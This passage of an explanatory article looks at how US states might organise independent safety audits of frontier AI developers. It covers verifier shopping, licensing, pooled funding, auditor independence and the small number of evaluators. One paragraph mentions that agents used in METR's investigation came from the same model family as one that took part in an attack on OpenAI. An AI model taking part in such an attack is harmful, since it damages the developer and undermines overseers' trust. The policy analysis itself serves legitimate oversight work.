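Letting developers choose their verifiers would make borderline safety programmes more likely to pass, even if every verifier were honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has such a programme and can choose from five verifiers, each with an independent 1 in 3 chance of judging it good enough. If the state picks one at random, the programme has a 33 per cent chance of passing. If the developer can discuss the programme with all five and then hire the most favourable, the chance rises to 87 per cent, because the probability that all five would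 fail it is (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13.

A state that wants to keep letting developers choose their verifiers could at least require them to disclose every verifier they approached. A company could still guess which verifier was lenient, but the disclosure would show whether it had approached others first.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, sees the same danger but thinks licensing would reduce it. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Under licensing, a lenient verifier could lose its licence, and with it all its clients. His argument is strong if the regulator can detect bad work. Gujarat's auditors became more honest under a system that included repeat tests, and without such tests the threat of losing a licence would be much weaker.

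Scholl acknowledges that random assignment could prevent companies from shopping for a lenient verifier, but objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to encourage better testing methods. The state could make verifiers compete on accuracy, instead of on pleasing the developer, by assigning more work to those whose results held up when someone repeated their tests.

Some supporters of licensing have a stake in it. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act. Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised California, proposed a similar system in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their involvement explains why the idea appears in several places at once, so agreement between the proposals is weaker evidence for licensing than it looks. The system in California's report would still address some of Scholl's objections, because testing would be compulsory and the state might assign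 the verifiers.

Another way to weaken the incentive is to pay evaluators from a common fund. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes one financed by companies and governments, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. This could work better for AI than for the FTC's privacy cases, because several large developers need similar assessments at the same time and could divide the cost by revenue or computing power. But a common fund alone does not guarantee access. Rif Saurous, an employee of METR, which already works at OpenAI without a fee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers will want to keep working with them.

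More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to let in several evaluation groups, give them the same access as company safety staff, and leave them full control over what they publish. If three groups could examine the same company, it would gain less by excluding one of them, and readers could compare their findings.

Compulsory audits carry a different risk. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that companies run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Facebook's two orders give some support to both views,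 because PwC did roughly what the weaker order required and the stricter order led to a much more critical report.

### Too few evaluators

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. CNBC notes that the leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people.

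A shortage of people may limit AI audits more than a shortage of money. METR's new funding commitments could in theory pay for more than 100 basic audits at the estimated $300,000 to $600,000 each. But Meta claimed that its second privacy assessment under the 2020 order took more than 200,000 hours, equivalent to about 50 people working full time for two years, or METR's whole staff. That figure may include Meta's own employees, and an AI audit could be smaller, but the Illinois law alone will require several developers to have one every year.

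AI agents can do some of the reading, as they did in METR's investigation at OpenAI, but they create another kind of dependence on the developer. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the agents free and that their model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by repeating some of the analysis with another company's model. CalCompute might also help if California gave evaluators computing time that no developer could withdraw.

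Supporters of licensing reply that steady demand will create more evaluators. Freedman expects an "influx of capital", and there are early signs of growth. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round. Large accounting and consulting firms could add people much faster, but most would need to learn how to test a frontier model.

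Illinois's audits begin in a year. If there are too few competent auditors by then, the state could allow more time or accept audits by people who can do little more than read the developer's own documents. Allowing more time would be safer, provided the developer had to publish which auditors it had approached and why each declined.
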